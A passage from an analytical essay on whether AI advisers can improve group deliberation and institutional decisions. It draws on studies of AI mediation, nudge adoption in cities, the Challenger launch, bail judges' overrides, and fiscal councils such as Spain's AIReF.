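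In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), the Habermas Machine's developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues, similarly warn that a statement meant to satisfy a thousand people might contain little of substance, and that people would struggle to tell whether it reflected opinions anyone had expressed. They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 tables of ten, and the AI would write a statement of common ground for each table. It would then merge these statements in groups of ten, and merge the ten results into a final statement. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage.

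If a group works in stages and each stage simply follows the majority, a proposal could win with the support of 216 people out of 1,000 (six people at each of six tables in each of six groups). The Habermas Machine looks for broad support rather than a bare majority, which should make this result less likely. But a view that the first stage leaves out would still be missing from every later stage.

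Other critics object to agreement as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the machine, including how its training data and voting rule reflect a particular view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues answered part of this objection in 2024, saying that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement without holding the same view.

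AI mediation also does little to reduce the time that participation takes. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that some groups may be much less willing to accept AI mediation. If people who distrust AI stay away, the rest may find it easier to agree, but the result will represent fewer people.

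### When everyone consults the same adviser

A majority vote can be more accurate than any of the voters because their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose five councillors vote on whether the levee is safe, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Now suppose all five follow one AI adviser that is right 80% of the time. Each councillor becomes more accurate, but they all make the same errors, so the council's accuracy falls from 84% to 80%.

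| Number of voters | Each judges alone, right 70% of the time | All follow one AI, right 80% of the time | Each follows a different AI, right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 78% | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 84% | 80% | 94% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 98% |

A council of five would do better if only some members followed the AI. With one follower and four independent voters, the council would be right about 86% of the time, and with two followers about 85%. If three members follow the AI, they always form a majority, so the other two votes make no difference.

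Full correlation is an extreme case. People often stick to their own answer when an AI disagrees, which makes each of them less accurate but keeps some independence in the group. People who judge separately also make some of the same mistakes, so a real council would gain less than the table suggests. Consulting different AI systems has the same limitation. A council can preserve more independence by having members record their own judgements before they see any advice, or by using the procedure with separate judgements and a tiebreaker.

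Shared errors also matter when people decide separately instead of voting. Suppose ten towns each ask an adviser whether their own levee will hold, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. On average, one town gets a wrong answer, whether the errors are unrelated or fully shared. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that three or more towns are wrong is about 7%, and the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the errors are fully shared, there is a 10% chance that all ten are wrong on the same night, and then no town has evacuation buses ready to lend to its neighbours.

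### Could AI create better-organised factions?

Tools for reasoning and coordination might divide society into a few factions. If each faction had its own trusted adviser, it could be peaceful internally and careful with most evidence, yet wrong about something important and hostile to the others. Suppose each adviser has a 90% chance of being right on any important question, and its errors are independent. The chance that it is right on all ten of the most important questions is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so roughly two factions in three would be wrong about at least one. Their members might never notice the error because they all consult the same adviser.

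AI advice may bring people together. In one experiment, advice from an ordinary chatbot moved opposing choices closer to each other. But members of a faction might choose a chatbot that favors their side, which the participants didn't do, so the effect may not carry over to factions.

Differences between factions can be useful. If five factions each have an adviser that is right 90% of the time, and the advisers' errors are unrelated, a majority of the advisers will be right on about 99% of questions. Giving every faction the same adviser would remove this source of disagreement, but all five would then be wrong together on 10% of questions. Several advisers are therefore better than one if the factions compare their answers and accept a common test when the answers differ.

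Qureshi recommends making the tools widely available so that no group gains a dangerous advantage. This would help prevent domination but not necessarily conflict, since the two countries in the first game have equally good advisers and still race. Factions would also need agreements they could verify, and mediation between them as well as within them.

The evidence that mediation would work between factions is slight. In the UK citizens' assembly, separate groups shifted in the same direction on five of the nine questions, so groups that deliberate separately don't always diverge. But all the groups used the same system, and the organisers had not sorted people into opposing camps. Mediation produced no shift on Brexit, where opinions were already entrenched.

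## Why institutions leave good evidence unused

A city council can commission advice, understand it and agree with it, and still carry on as before. A person who ignores good advice is usually defending an answer they already had. In an organisation, one official may accept the advice while a second controls the budget and a third would have to do the work, so persuading one of them may not change what the organisation does.

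### Seventy-three trials in US cities

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) measured how often cities act on evidence they helped produce. Between 2015 and 2019, departments in 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services. Each trial tested a nudge, such as a simpler letter about an unpaid fine, by sending it to randomly chosen residents and comparing their responses with other residents'. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%.

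These improvements should have been easy to adopt. Letters and emails cost little, city staff had helped design them, and each city had dealt with legal and political objections before its trial began. The team gave each city a short report in plain language. Years later, 14 of the 15 officials who said they remembered the results recalled them correctly.

Even so, departments adopted a tested nudge after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%). Before publishing, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly researchers and nudge unit staff, to predict the adoption rates.

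| Result of the trial | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| No effect or a negative one | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Positive, but not statistically significant | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Positive and statistically significant | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| All trials | 32% | 27% (20 of 73) |

The forecasters were nearly right about the overall adoption rate, but they greatly overestimated how much cities would respond to the evidence. Adoption rose with effect size, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but chance could explain that difference.

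The best predictor of adoption was whether the city already sent the communication before the trial. Departments adopted the nudge in 14 of the 21 trials that altered an existing letter or message (67%), but only 6 of the 52 that created a new one (12%). The forecasters had expected 41% and 30%, respectively.

The published figures also make it possible to work out adoption for each combination of the two factors:

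| | Statistically significant improvement | No significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Altered an existing communication | 9 of 10 adopted | 5 of 11 adopted |
| Created a new communication | 1 of 23 adopted | 5 of 29 adopted |

Although the numbers are small, departments that already sent a letter seem to have used the evidence quite well. Departments that had created a new letter abandoned it almost every time, even when it had clearly worked. These trials largely determine the average, which is why evidence seemed hardly to matter overall.

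### Inertia, cost and priorities

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. A department has to decide whether to send anything, and then what to write. If it already sends a yearly letter, it has the staff and the routine, and only needs to change the wording. A letter created for a trial has no routine behind it, so it tends to disappear when the trial ends. This fits the 46 cases in which departments didn't adopt a new communication, because in every one the department sent nothing afterwards rather than a different version.

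The cost of postage and printing does not seem to explain why departments kept so few new communications. On paper, they kept 2 of 28 new communications and 9 of 14 existing ones. Online, where sending another message costs almost nothing, they kept 4 of 24 new messages and 5 of 6 existing ones, so the gap between new and existing was at least as large.

This comparison casts doubt on the cost of materials as an explanation, but it is weaker evidence against staff time, which emails also require. The gap remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, so differences in how well cities are run don't explain it. But trials weren't randomly assigned to use an existing communication, so some other difference between the two kinds of trial may have contributed.

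A follow-up survey asked officials what would help them adopt successful nudges. The respondents were officials from 25 trials whose nudges had worked but gone unused, and 45 officials from elsewhere. Both groups said it would help most if senior decision-makers made adoption a priority, and rated stronger evidence and reminders among the least helpful options. One official described evaluation as an "extra" on top of people's regular jobs, which gets lower priority unless a manager expects it.

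DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the cities gained only about a third of what they could have gained by adopting every nudge that helped. Better evidence alone would have added little. The overall pattern suggests that adoption would have risen only from 27% to about 30% if the 40 weaker results had been as convincing as the 33 clear successes. An AI adviser that wrote better letters would have faced the same problem of low adoption.

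### Brazilian mayors who heard about research

Telling officials about research can nonetheless change policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention in 2016. They invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor presented trials showing that such letters work, showed the mayors a template and gave them a written summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

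Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7%. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised the chance by about 4 points. The attendance estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about zero to 21 points. Hjort and colleagues point out that reminder letters are cheap and easy to introduce, and that a recommendation without any research might have worked as well.

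A separate experiment showed that municipal officials wanted research findings. The 764 participants could trade lottery tickets, which gave them a chance to win a trip to the United States, for the results of a study of early-childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36 and moved their estimates towards the results they saw, though about a quarter didn't change their estimates at all.

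The Brazilian and American results seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. Hjort and colleagues measured how much adoption rose when mayors received information, while DellaVigna and colleagues measured how often departments that already had the information acted on it. About 68% of the Brazilian municipalities would not have used reminders without the session. If the session discouraged nobody from using reminders, and if the mayors who attended were typical, it persuaded about 15% of the attending mayors who would not otherwise have used them (10.3 / 68.3). That is close to the 12% of new communications that US departments kept. Information made a difference in Brazil because some mayors had lacked it, but most of those who received it still didn't act.

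DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data to see whether the session had more influence on cities that already sent letters. In one model, the session persuaded 42% of those cities to use all the recommended wording, compared with 3% of other cities. This is weak support for inertia, because the original researchers had not recorded which cities sent letters beforehand, and a different model also fits the data well. When DellaVigna and colleagues counted cities that used only part of the recommended wording, the first model gave a persuasion rate above 200%, which is impossible.

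### The Challenger launch decision

In the American and Brazilian studies, good evidence mostly went unused without anyone arguing against it. By contrast, before the space shuttle Challenger launched, managers discussed correct advice for more than two hours and then overruled it. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the seals in a joint of the right booster rocket had failed to contain hot gas.

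Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had feared this the day before. The joints relied on rubber rings called O-rings, which stiffen in the cold and seal more slowly. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, compared this to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any previous launch.

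Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged the reasoning. Soot had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, so temperature did not obviously explain the problem. Boisjoly replied that much more soot had leaked on the coldest launch. When the others asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't, because he still lacked the data he had been trying to get since October. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

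Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call to recommend launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

The managers consulted the engineers, whose advice was correct, but didn't believe them because the standard of proof had been reversed. Contractors normally had to show that a shuttle was ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, his team instead tried to prove that the booster would fail, and couldn't.

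This was a mistake even without hindsight, because a disaster would do far more harm than a delay. Suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm and losing the shuttle and its crew does 1,000. Launching is then the better choice only if waiting for warmer weather would reduce the chance of disaster by less than 0.1 percentage points. Thiokol's managers called the temperature data inconclusive, but inconclusive data could not justify the launch, because it could not establish that the added risk was that small.

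The advice then never reached the people with final authority. Marshall's managers considered the matter settled at their own level and did not tell Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, or Jesse Moore, the NASA official above him, that the engineers had objected. For Aldrich and Moore, the failure therefore came at the consultation stage. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

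The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. In his account, Lund put more weight on confusion about who had to prove what. Both explanations could be true, because a company that wants to please its customer may readily accept the customer's standard of proof.

### Judges who override an algorithm

People are sometimes right to overrule an adviser. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) tested whether bail judges overrule an algorithm for good reasons. In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, 62 judges decided whether to release or detain defendants before trial in 37,855 cases. The algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations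 to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

Judges might override the algorithm simply because they prefer to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

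Some of those 80 had stayed in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues looked at how misconduct changed as judges released a larger share of low-scoring defendants, and used this to estimate what would have happened if all of them had gone free.

On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Roughly 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random ones.

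The better judges apparently made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they placed more importance on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others placed more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

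### When an override is justified

When an official and an algorithm disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the official should override the algorithm only in cases where they would be right more than half the time. Even an official with extra information makes decisions worse by overriding if they are right in only 45% of disagreements.

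An organisation could keep records of overrides and give more freedom to officials who have done well. But the records would miss some mistakes, because a judge who detains a defendant against the algorithm's recommendation, for example, doesn't find out whether that person would have come to court.

Officials also have good reason to override an algorithm whose objective leaves out something important. This was less of a problem in the bail study, because the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. But a mayor deciding whether to evacuate has to weigh lives, costs and people's freedom to stay at home. So the finding that 90% of these judges would have done better to follow an algorithm doesn't show that 90% of mayors should follow an AI adviser.

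Institutions also have reason to doubt advice about conditions outside the adviser's experience. A system trained on the first 24 shuttle flights, all of which had returned safely, might have recommended launching Challenger. The engineers objected that none of those flights had taken place in such cold weather.

### Blame and the pull of a recommendation

A recommendation can influence officials even if it tells them nothing new. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that judges' decisions changed even when the predictions of risk did not. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes.

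Fear of blame can also make judges harsher. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct by defendants changed little. Officials who follow advice more often are therefore not necessarily using it better.

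### AI in the civil service

Recent UK trials of AI in government mostly concern office work. The government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* gave 20,000 employees an AI assistant in their usual office software for three months in late 2024. IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver* reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day.

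The Department for Work and Pensions ran a six-month trial of Copilot with 3,549 staff and evaluated efficiency, job satisfaction and the quality of work (DWP, 2026). Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports that staff saved 19 minutes a day and that 73% said their work had improved. These results relied on self-reports, and the department had not allocated licences at random and had no measurements from before the trial.

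A third evaluation was less favourable. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that in a trial with 1,000 staff at the Department for Business and Trade, the tool saved the most time on written tasks but made scheduling and creating images slower. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

All three trials used tools from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may save more time. But time saved on drafting is little evidence that a minister chose a better policy. Drafting can still affect decisions, since a minister may never hear of a study that an AI-written briefing leaves out. A department could test whether such briefings help by randomly assigning comparable decisions to teams with and without AI advice, then checking which choices turned out better. The bail studies come closer to this test, although they concern a simple scoring system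 rather than an LLM.

### Five causes, and what better AI could change

Institutions leave good advice unused for at least five reasons, each of which would look different in the river town. More than one may apply to the same decision.

| Cause | In the river town | Could better AI change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable doubt about the adviser | The mayor can't tell whether the flood forecast is reliable | Yes, where people can check its record |
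| Inertia | Everyone agrees with the evacuation plan, but nobody has the job of updating it | Partly, by doing some of the work |
| Lack of authority | The engineer believes the forecast but can't order an evacuation | Only if it can reach someone who can |
| Blame | The mayor fears ridicule if the river doesn't flood | Only if following the advice protects the mayor |
| Conflicting interests | A council member owns shops that would have to close | Rarely |

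Greater accuracy helps most when people have reasonable doubts about the advice. At the Challenger meeting, an AI adviser might have used the records of earlier flights to estimate the risk at 26°F, which Boisjoly couldn't do. But it could not have supplied the missing tests, and its estimate would have had a wide margin of error. Managers who wanted proof that the booster would fail could have dismissed the estimate as inconclusive too.

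AI could reduce inertia by taking over work that nobody has time for, such as drafting a new letter, scheduling it and tracking the replies. It couldn't make senior managers treat the work as a priority, which city officials said they needed most. AI could also fit its recommendations to existing routines. Adding evacuation routes to the yearly water bill may be less effective than sending a dedicated leaflet, but the town is more likely to keep doing it. If adoption rates followed the US pattern, at 67% for the bill and 12% for the leaflet, the leaflet would have to be more than five times as effective to do as much good on average.

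A lack of authority is harder to fix with software. An AI system that monitored NASA's meetings could have sent the engineers' objections straight to Aldrich, but only if somebody had allowed it to bypass the usual channels. The Commission found that Marshall's managers tended to keep potentially serious problems to themselves and try to resolve them internally, so they would have had little reason to welcome such a system.

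The bail studies suggest that official recommendations can reduce the fear of blame, as Shulman hoped they would for local officials in Wuhan. But this protection comes from the recommendation's official status, so it can also make bad advice easier to follow. Public records of who ignored good advice might create pressure to follow it.

Better advice can resolve a conflict of interests only if someone has misjudged their own interests. Thiokol's managers wanted to keep a customer, but losing a shuttle threatened the company far more than a delay did, so even an adviser concerned only with its profits could have recommended waiting. But if the council member's shops stand on high ground, closing them would cost money while the flood would harm other people, and a more accurate forecast would not change that.

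## Whether publicly tested advice would be harder to ignore

Carl Shulman suggests that officials who fear blame might act on good advice if ignoring it became the riskier choice. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagines an adviser called HonestGPT that anyone can consult and that everyone knows gives the best available estimates. A politician could defend buying a vaccine that failed by pointing to the adviser's recommendation, but would have no such excuse for going against it before a disaster, and ignoring the adviser would come to look like misconduct.

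The argument has four premises:

1. The adviser's record is legible, meaning that people who aren't experts can see how good it is.
2. Rival political camps accept the record.
3. Voters notice when an official goes against the advice.
4. Voters punish the official for it.

### Whether people could read the record

Shulman compares the adviser's effect to the rules of journalism. Even unreliable news outlets seldom invent a source, because outsiders can easily catch them. It is much safer to mislead readers with true stories, for example by reporting one crime after another by members of some group, so that readers overestimate how common such crimes are. Shulman thinks a tested AI could let people check for this too, by estimating which false beliefs an article produces. Anyone could repeat the query, so lies about the AI's answer would be easy to expose.

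Public testing would most plausibly make advice harder to ignore for short-term forecasts, where AI systems already have public scores. A track record is much less informative about rare disasters. Suppose an adviser puts the chance that a levee fails at 1% a year, and the levee holds for 20 years. The chance of that is 82% if the adviser is right, but still 36% if the real risk is 5% a year. The 20 years would therefore be weak evidence that the adviser hadn't badly understated the danger.

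Shulman proposes testing which rules of reasoning lead AI systems to accurate answers on questions where the truth is known, then holding the adviser to those rules on harder questions. His example from science is the Registered Report, where a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results. By his account, only about half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them, while Registered Reports have held up about as well as their statistics imply. He would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, to see whether the rules prevent deception. Few voters could follow such tests, though, so most would have to trust whoever ran them.

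### The Waseda experiment

People may also misread an honest adviser's record. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) studied this with 262 participants from Waseda University's student pool in Tokyo. The participants played a game about guessing the colour of a hidden pot, which was equally likely to be blue or red. A blue pot held three blue balls and two red ones, and a red pot held the reverse. In each round an adviser drew three balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and recommended a colour to a guesser. The pot stayed the same for 10 or 20 rounds, and nobody learned its colour until the end.

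Unbiased advisers earned points when the guesser was right, while biased advisers earned points whenever the guesser chose one particular colour. Guessers knew only the chance that their adviser was unbiased, which was 50%, 80% or 100% depending on the group. Some guessers had a human adviser and others had a bot.

A guesser with no other information should always follow the recommendation. The majority colour among the three balls matches the pot 64.8% of the time, and a biased adviser's colour is right half the time. Even if the adviser has a 50% chance of being biased, following the first recommendation is right 0.5 × 64.8% + 0.5 × 50% = 57.4% of the time, while doing the opposite is right only 42.6% of the time.

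Guessers followed possibly biased human advisers only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow an adviser who had just switched colours or who kept repeating the same one. Kamijo and colleagues call this a dilemma, because people take changing advice as a sign of ignorance and repeating it as a sign of bias. The table converts their estimates into changes in the odds that a guesser followed the advice.

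| Adviser | After a switch of colour | For each further repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human, possibly biased | −57% | −22% |
| Bot, possibly biased | −53% | −6% (could be chance) |
| Human, certainly unbiased | −61% | +20% (could be chance) |
| Bot, certainly unbiased | −42% (could be chance) | +29% (could be chance) |

Kamijo and colleagues conclude that compliance substantially recovers with algorithmic advisers, but their results support a more modest claim. Using a bot as the adviser raised compliance by about 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from −1 to 13. Guaranteeing that the adviser was unbiased raised it by about 8 points, so the guarantee mattered at least as much as using a bot. A bot that might be biased also lost nearly as much trust as a human adviser when it changed its recommendation.

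The bots' advantage was largest, at 15 points, when the adviser was in fact biased. This didn't help the guessers, because a biased adviser's colour is right only half the time. Guessers with bots made more correct guesses overall, but the bots also gave better advice. They used every ball drawn so far, while human advisers relied mostly on the latest three.

These bots were much simpler than an LLM. The researchers told guessers the exact rules the bots followed, including a 10% rate of random error, and nobody can describe an LLM's behaviour so completely. Only 58 people had a bot adviser, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. Still, the results suggest a problem for a public adviser that has to revise its forecasts as evidence comes in during an epidemic. Proof that the adviser has no agenda might stop people from distrusting a steady message, but they might still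 take each revision as a sign that it doesn't know what will happen.

Guessers who could draw one ball of their own each round followed wrong recommendations less often than those who couldn't, and they were no less accurate overall. Citizens who can check a small part of the evidence themselves may therefore judge an adviser better, even if they have far less information than it does.

### Getting rival camps to accept the same adviser

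An adviser that only one party trusts would give the other party's voters no reason to punish anyone for ignoring its advice. Shulman proposes that computer scientists on the left and the right each train their own model to predict events accurately, then examine its internal workings to find what it represents as true. He expects the two sides to get the same answers, and thinks that agreement between opponents would impress even a voter who understood none of the details. Scientists of every religion likewise agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived, although their religions' creation stories conflict.

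Lukas Finnveden similarly proposes in his Forethought essay that institutions with different political affiliations could all verify one central system, or each could train its own truth-seeking AI and see whether the results converge. His *Project ideas* adds that opposition parties and foreign allies may need enough technical skill to repeat a developer's key experiments, or even a whole training run. Developers would have to reveal how they trained the system, which conflicts with their wish to protect trade secrets.

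Agreement between rival systems is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. Suppose two advisers are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, they agree 82% of the time, and when they agree they are right about 99% of the time. If they learned from the same text and make the same errors, they always agree but are still right only 90% of the time. The chatbots that recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters also agreed with one another. Rival teams would therefore need to train their systems on different data, as well as have different politics.

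Finnveden also suggests a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to advise on policy. His model is the Congressional Budget Office, which the US Congress set up in the 1970s to reduce its reliance on the president's budget staff. He cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed that the office's forecasts had been credible for both parties' bills, and none disagreed. However, the doubt is about whether people other than economists would accept such advice.

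Public trust in AI may not make all this easier. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports a survey in which 58% of people trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted their elected officials. The question was about each person's own chatbot, so two neighbours could both say yes while relying on systems that give them opposite advice.

Finnveden suggests that people could agree now that certain AI-based methods are reliable and go on record as trusting them. People accept a method more willingly before they know what it will conclude, because once the answers are out, anyone who dislikes them has a reason to deny that the method works.

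Both parties on a town council might approve a method for estimating how many lives a higher levee would save, and publish it before anyone uses it. A party that disliked the estimate would then have to explain what was wrong with a method it had approved. This would work best on new questions, because on old ones each side can often guess the answer and will bargain over the method with that answer in mind. The party that disliked the estimate could also accept the method and claim that someone had applied it badly.

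### Whether voters would notice and punish

Voters can't punish officials for ignoring advice if the voters never heard about it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a tool that would attach context to misleading material anywhere on the internet, using notes that a large proportion of readers find helpful. A similar tool could show an adviser's forecast beside a politician's speech. Shulman thinks 5% of voters could be enough to swing elections, so on his view not everyone would need to read the forecast.

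The weaker premise is that politicians will be punished for ignoring the advice. Shulman says they would look worse if they went against it and things then went wrong, so the penalty depends on a bad outcome. Suppose a mayor gains 2 percentage points of the vote by ignoring a flood warning, because shopkeepers want to stay open. The chance of a flood is 30%. If it comes, the ignored warning has a 50% chance of becoming an election issue, which would lose the mayor 10 points. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 points, which is less than the 2 points gained, so the mayor still has an incentive to ignore the warning.

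The problem is worse for rare catastrophes. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance of disaster in a four-year term is about 4%, and the expected loss falls to 0.2 points. If a disaster is so large that no election follows, voters can't punish anyone for it. If voters punished the decision regardless of the outcome, the expected loss would be 5 points in both cases. But people tend to judge decisions by their results, and a mayor who ignored a warning may be popular for it if the night stayed dry.

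Elected officials seem to worry about how their use of advice will look. The US bail judges who followed more recommendations to detain just before a re-election vote apparently did so more to protect themselves than to protect the public.

### Fiscal councils and the duty to comply or explain

Many countries already have a public adviser of roughly this kind, an independent fiscal council that assesses the government's budget plans and forecasts. The IMF's *The Functions and Impact of Fiscal Councils* gives a rationale close to Shulman's, that such councils can make bad policies and broken commitments more damaging to a government's reputation and electoral prospects.

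Spain's council, AIReF, has a legal power that most advisers lack. Under the "comply or explain" principle, public bodies must give their reasons if they don't follow its recommendations, as AIReF (2026) reminded the finance ministry in a letter that July. AIReF is also unusually well resourced. The European Commission's report on *the capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) lists 67 staff and a budget of around €11 million, compared with 6.5 staff and around €900,000 for the median EU council.

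The Ministerio de Hacienda's published reply, *Seguimiento de las recomendaciones al Informe sobre la ejecución presupuestaria, deuda pública* (2026), deals with four recommendations.

| AIReF's recommendation | The ministry's answer |
|---|---|
| Set out a realistic and credible medium-term budget strategy | Spain already has one |
| Present a corrective plan, because central government broke the national spending rule in 2025 | The overspending has to be seen in context; no plan promised |
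| Start preventive measures for three local authorities that may break the rule | The ministry doesn't supervise two of them, and may lack the data until the fourth quarter |
| Monitor the budgets of three towns | It will check the second-quarter figures and write to any town at risk |

Only the request about the three towns produced a clear commitment. On the corrective plan, which AIReF regards as a legal obligation, the ministry referred to its answer from the year before. On the budget strategy, Crónica Económica reported that the government had responded to recommendations from late 2024 by promising to follow AIReF's advice on medium-term planning. AIReF was still making the same recommendation in May and July 2026. Evidently, a government can commit to advice in advance and later decide that it has already complied.

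The ministry's argument may be reasonable. It pointed out that the 2025 deficit was 2.4% of GDP, smaller than planned, and that parliament had twice rejected the government's new deficit targets that July. The duty to explain at least puts these reasons in writing, where others can assess them.

A government can also leave the council little to assess. Ara reported in October 2025 that AIReF had criticised the lack of a state budget, saying it made debate and oversight impossible. According to The Corner, the finance minister refused to meet AIReF's outgoing president, and the chairman of the parliamentary finance committee did not arrange the final hearing the president had asked for.

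Across countries, fiscal councils have a clearer effect on forecasts than on decisions. In *Does oversight pay off?*, Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026) studied 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019, using the fact that councils began work at different dates to estimate their effect. Governments' forecasts of economic growth became more accurate within two years of a council's creation, and their forecasts of revenue and spending did so after four to five years. Metz and colleagues think governments became more careful because sustained scrutiny put their reputations at risk. This supports part of Shulman's argument, since officials changed what they published once councils were checking it.

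The evidence that councils improve budgets themselves is weaker. The OECD's *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026) cites research linking councils to stronger budget balances and greater compliance with fiscal rules. But a government that creates a council may already intend to be careful with money, in which case its budgets would have been better anyway. A larger test is beginning under amended EU law. *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play* (Grevesmühl, 2025) describes the law's comply-or-explain provision, which member states had to adopt by the end of 2025.

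### How officials could get around the adviser

An official who dislikes one adviser's answer can ask another. Suppose a mayor wants support for a bad plan and can consult ten AI advisers, each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. The chance that at least one endorses the plan is about 65%, and the mayor could then truthfully cite that adviser's excellent public record. A law could prevent this by naming the adviser and the question in advance, but governments may also influence who runs the adviser. The European Commission found that finance ministries often have a strong say in who leads a fiscal council.

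Shulman thinks an AI built to protect its users' political or religious beliefs would have to reason differently about those subjects than about code or plumbing. Outsiders could detect this by checking whether it applies the same standards of evidence to both. Finding a difference would discredit the AI only with people who already wanted an honest adviser.

Officials could also keep the advice secret. If the public can consult the same adviser, secrecy achieves little on questions that depend on public information. In a military crisis, though, the government's version would have intelligence that the public lacks, and its answer could differ from the public one for good reasons. If governments had to publish every answer, officials might stop asking questions whose answers could embarrass them.

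A dispute about values is harder to settle than one about facts. On the earlier figures, evacuation does 1 unit of harm and the flood does 20, so the mayor should evacuate whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%. A mayor who thinks that forcing people from their homes does 7 units of harm would evacuate only above 35%, and could accept a 30% forecast and still do nothing. No forecasting record could show that this mayor is wrong. The Spanish ministry similarly asked for the overspending to be weighed against falling debt and defence commitments. Shulman points out that arguments about values often contain factual claims. For example, people once argued that women should not enter a profession because they did not want to. A trusted adviser could test such claims. It could also prompt the mayor to state the number 7, so that voters could decide whether they agree.

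If accountability did make officials follow advice more often, it could also make them follow advice they had good reason to reject. Suppose an official who wrongly overrules the adviser receives 10 units of blame, while one who wrongly follows it receives only 1. An official who is 70% sure that the adviser is wrong expects 0.7 units of blame for following it and 0.3 × 10 = 3 units for overruling it. Overruling is safer only if the official is more than about 91% sure. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch could not have put a figure like that on their fears. A duty to comply or explain might protect such people by letting them record their reasons before anyone knew the outcome, but only if those who later assigned blame were willing to judge the reasons.

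## How better advice can serve harmful goals

Suppose an AI adviser works out which of the four sections of the river town's levee is weakest. An engineer trying to protect the town would reinforce that section, and a saboteur trying to flood it would attack the same one. If each can work on only one section, the advice raises their chance of choosing the right one from one in four to near certainty.

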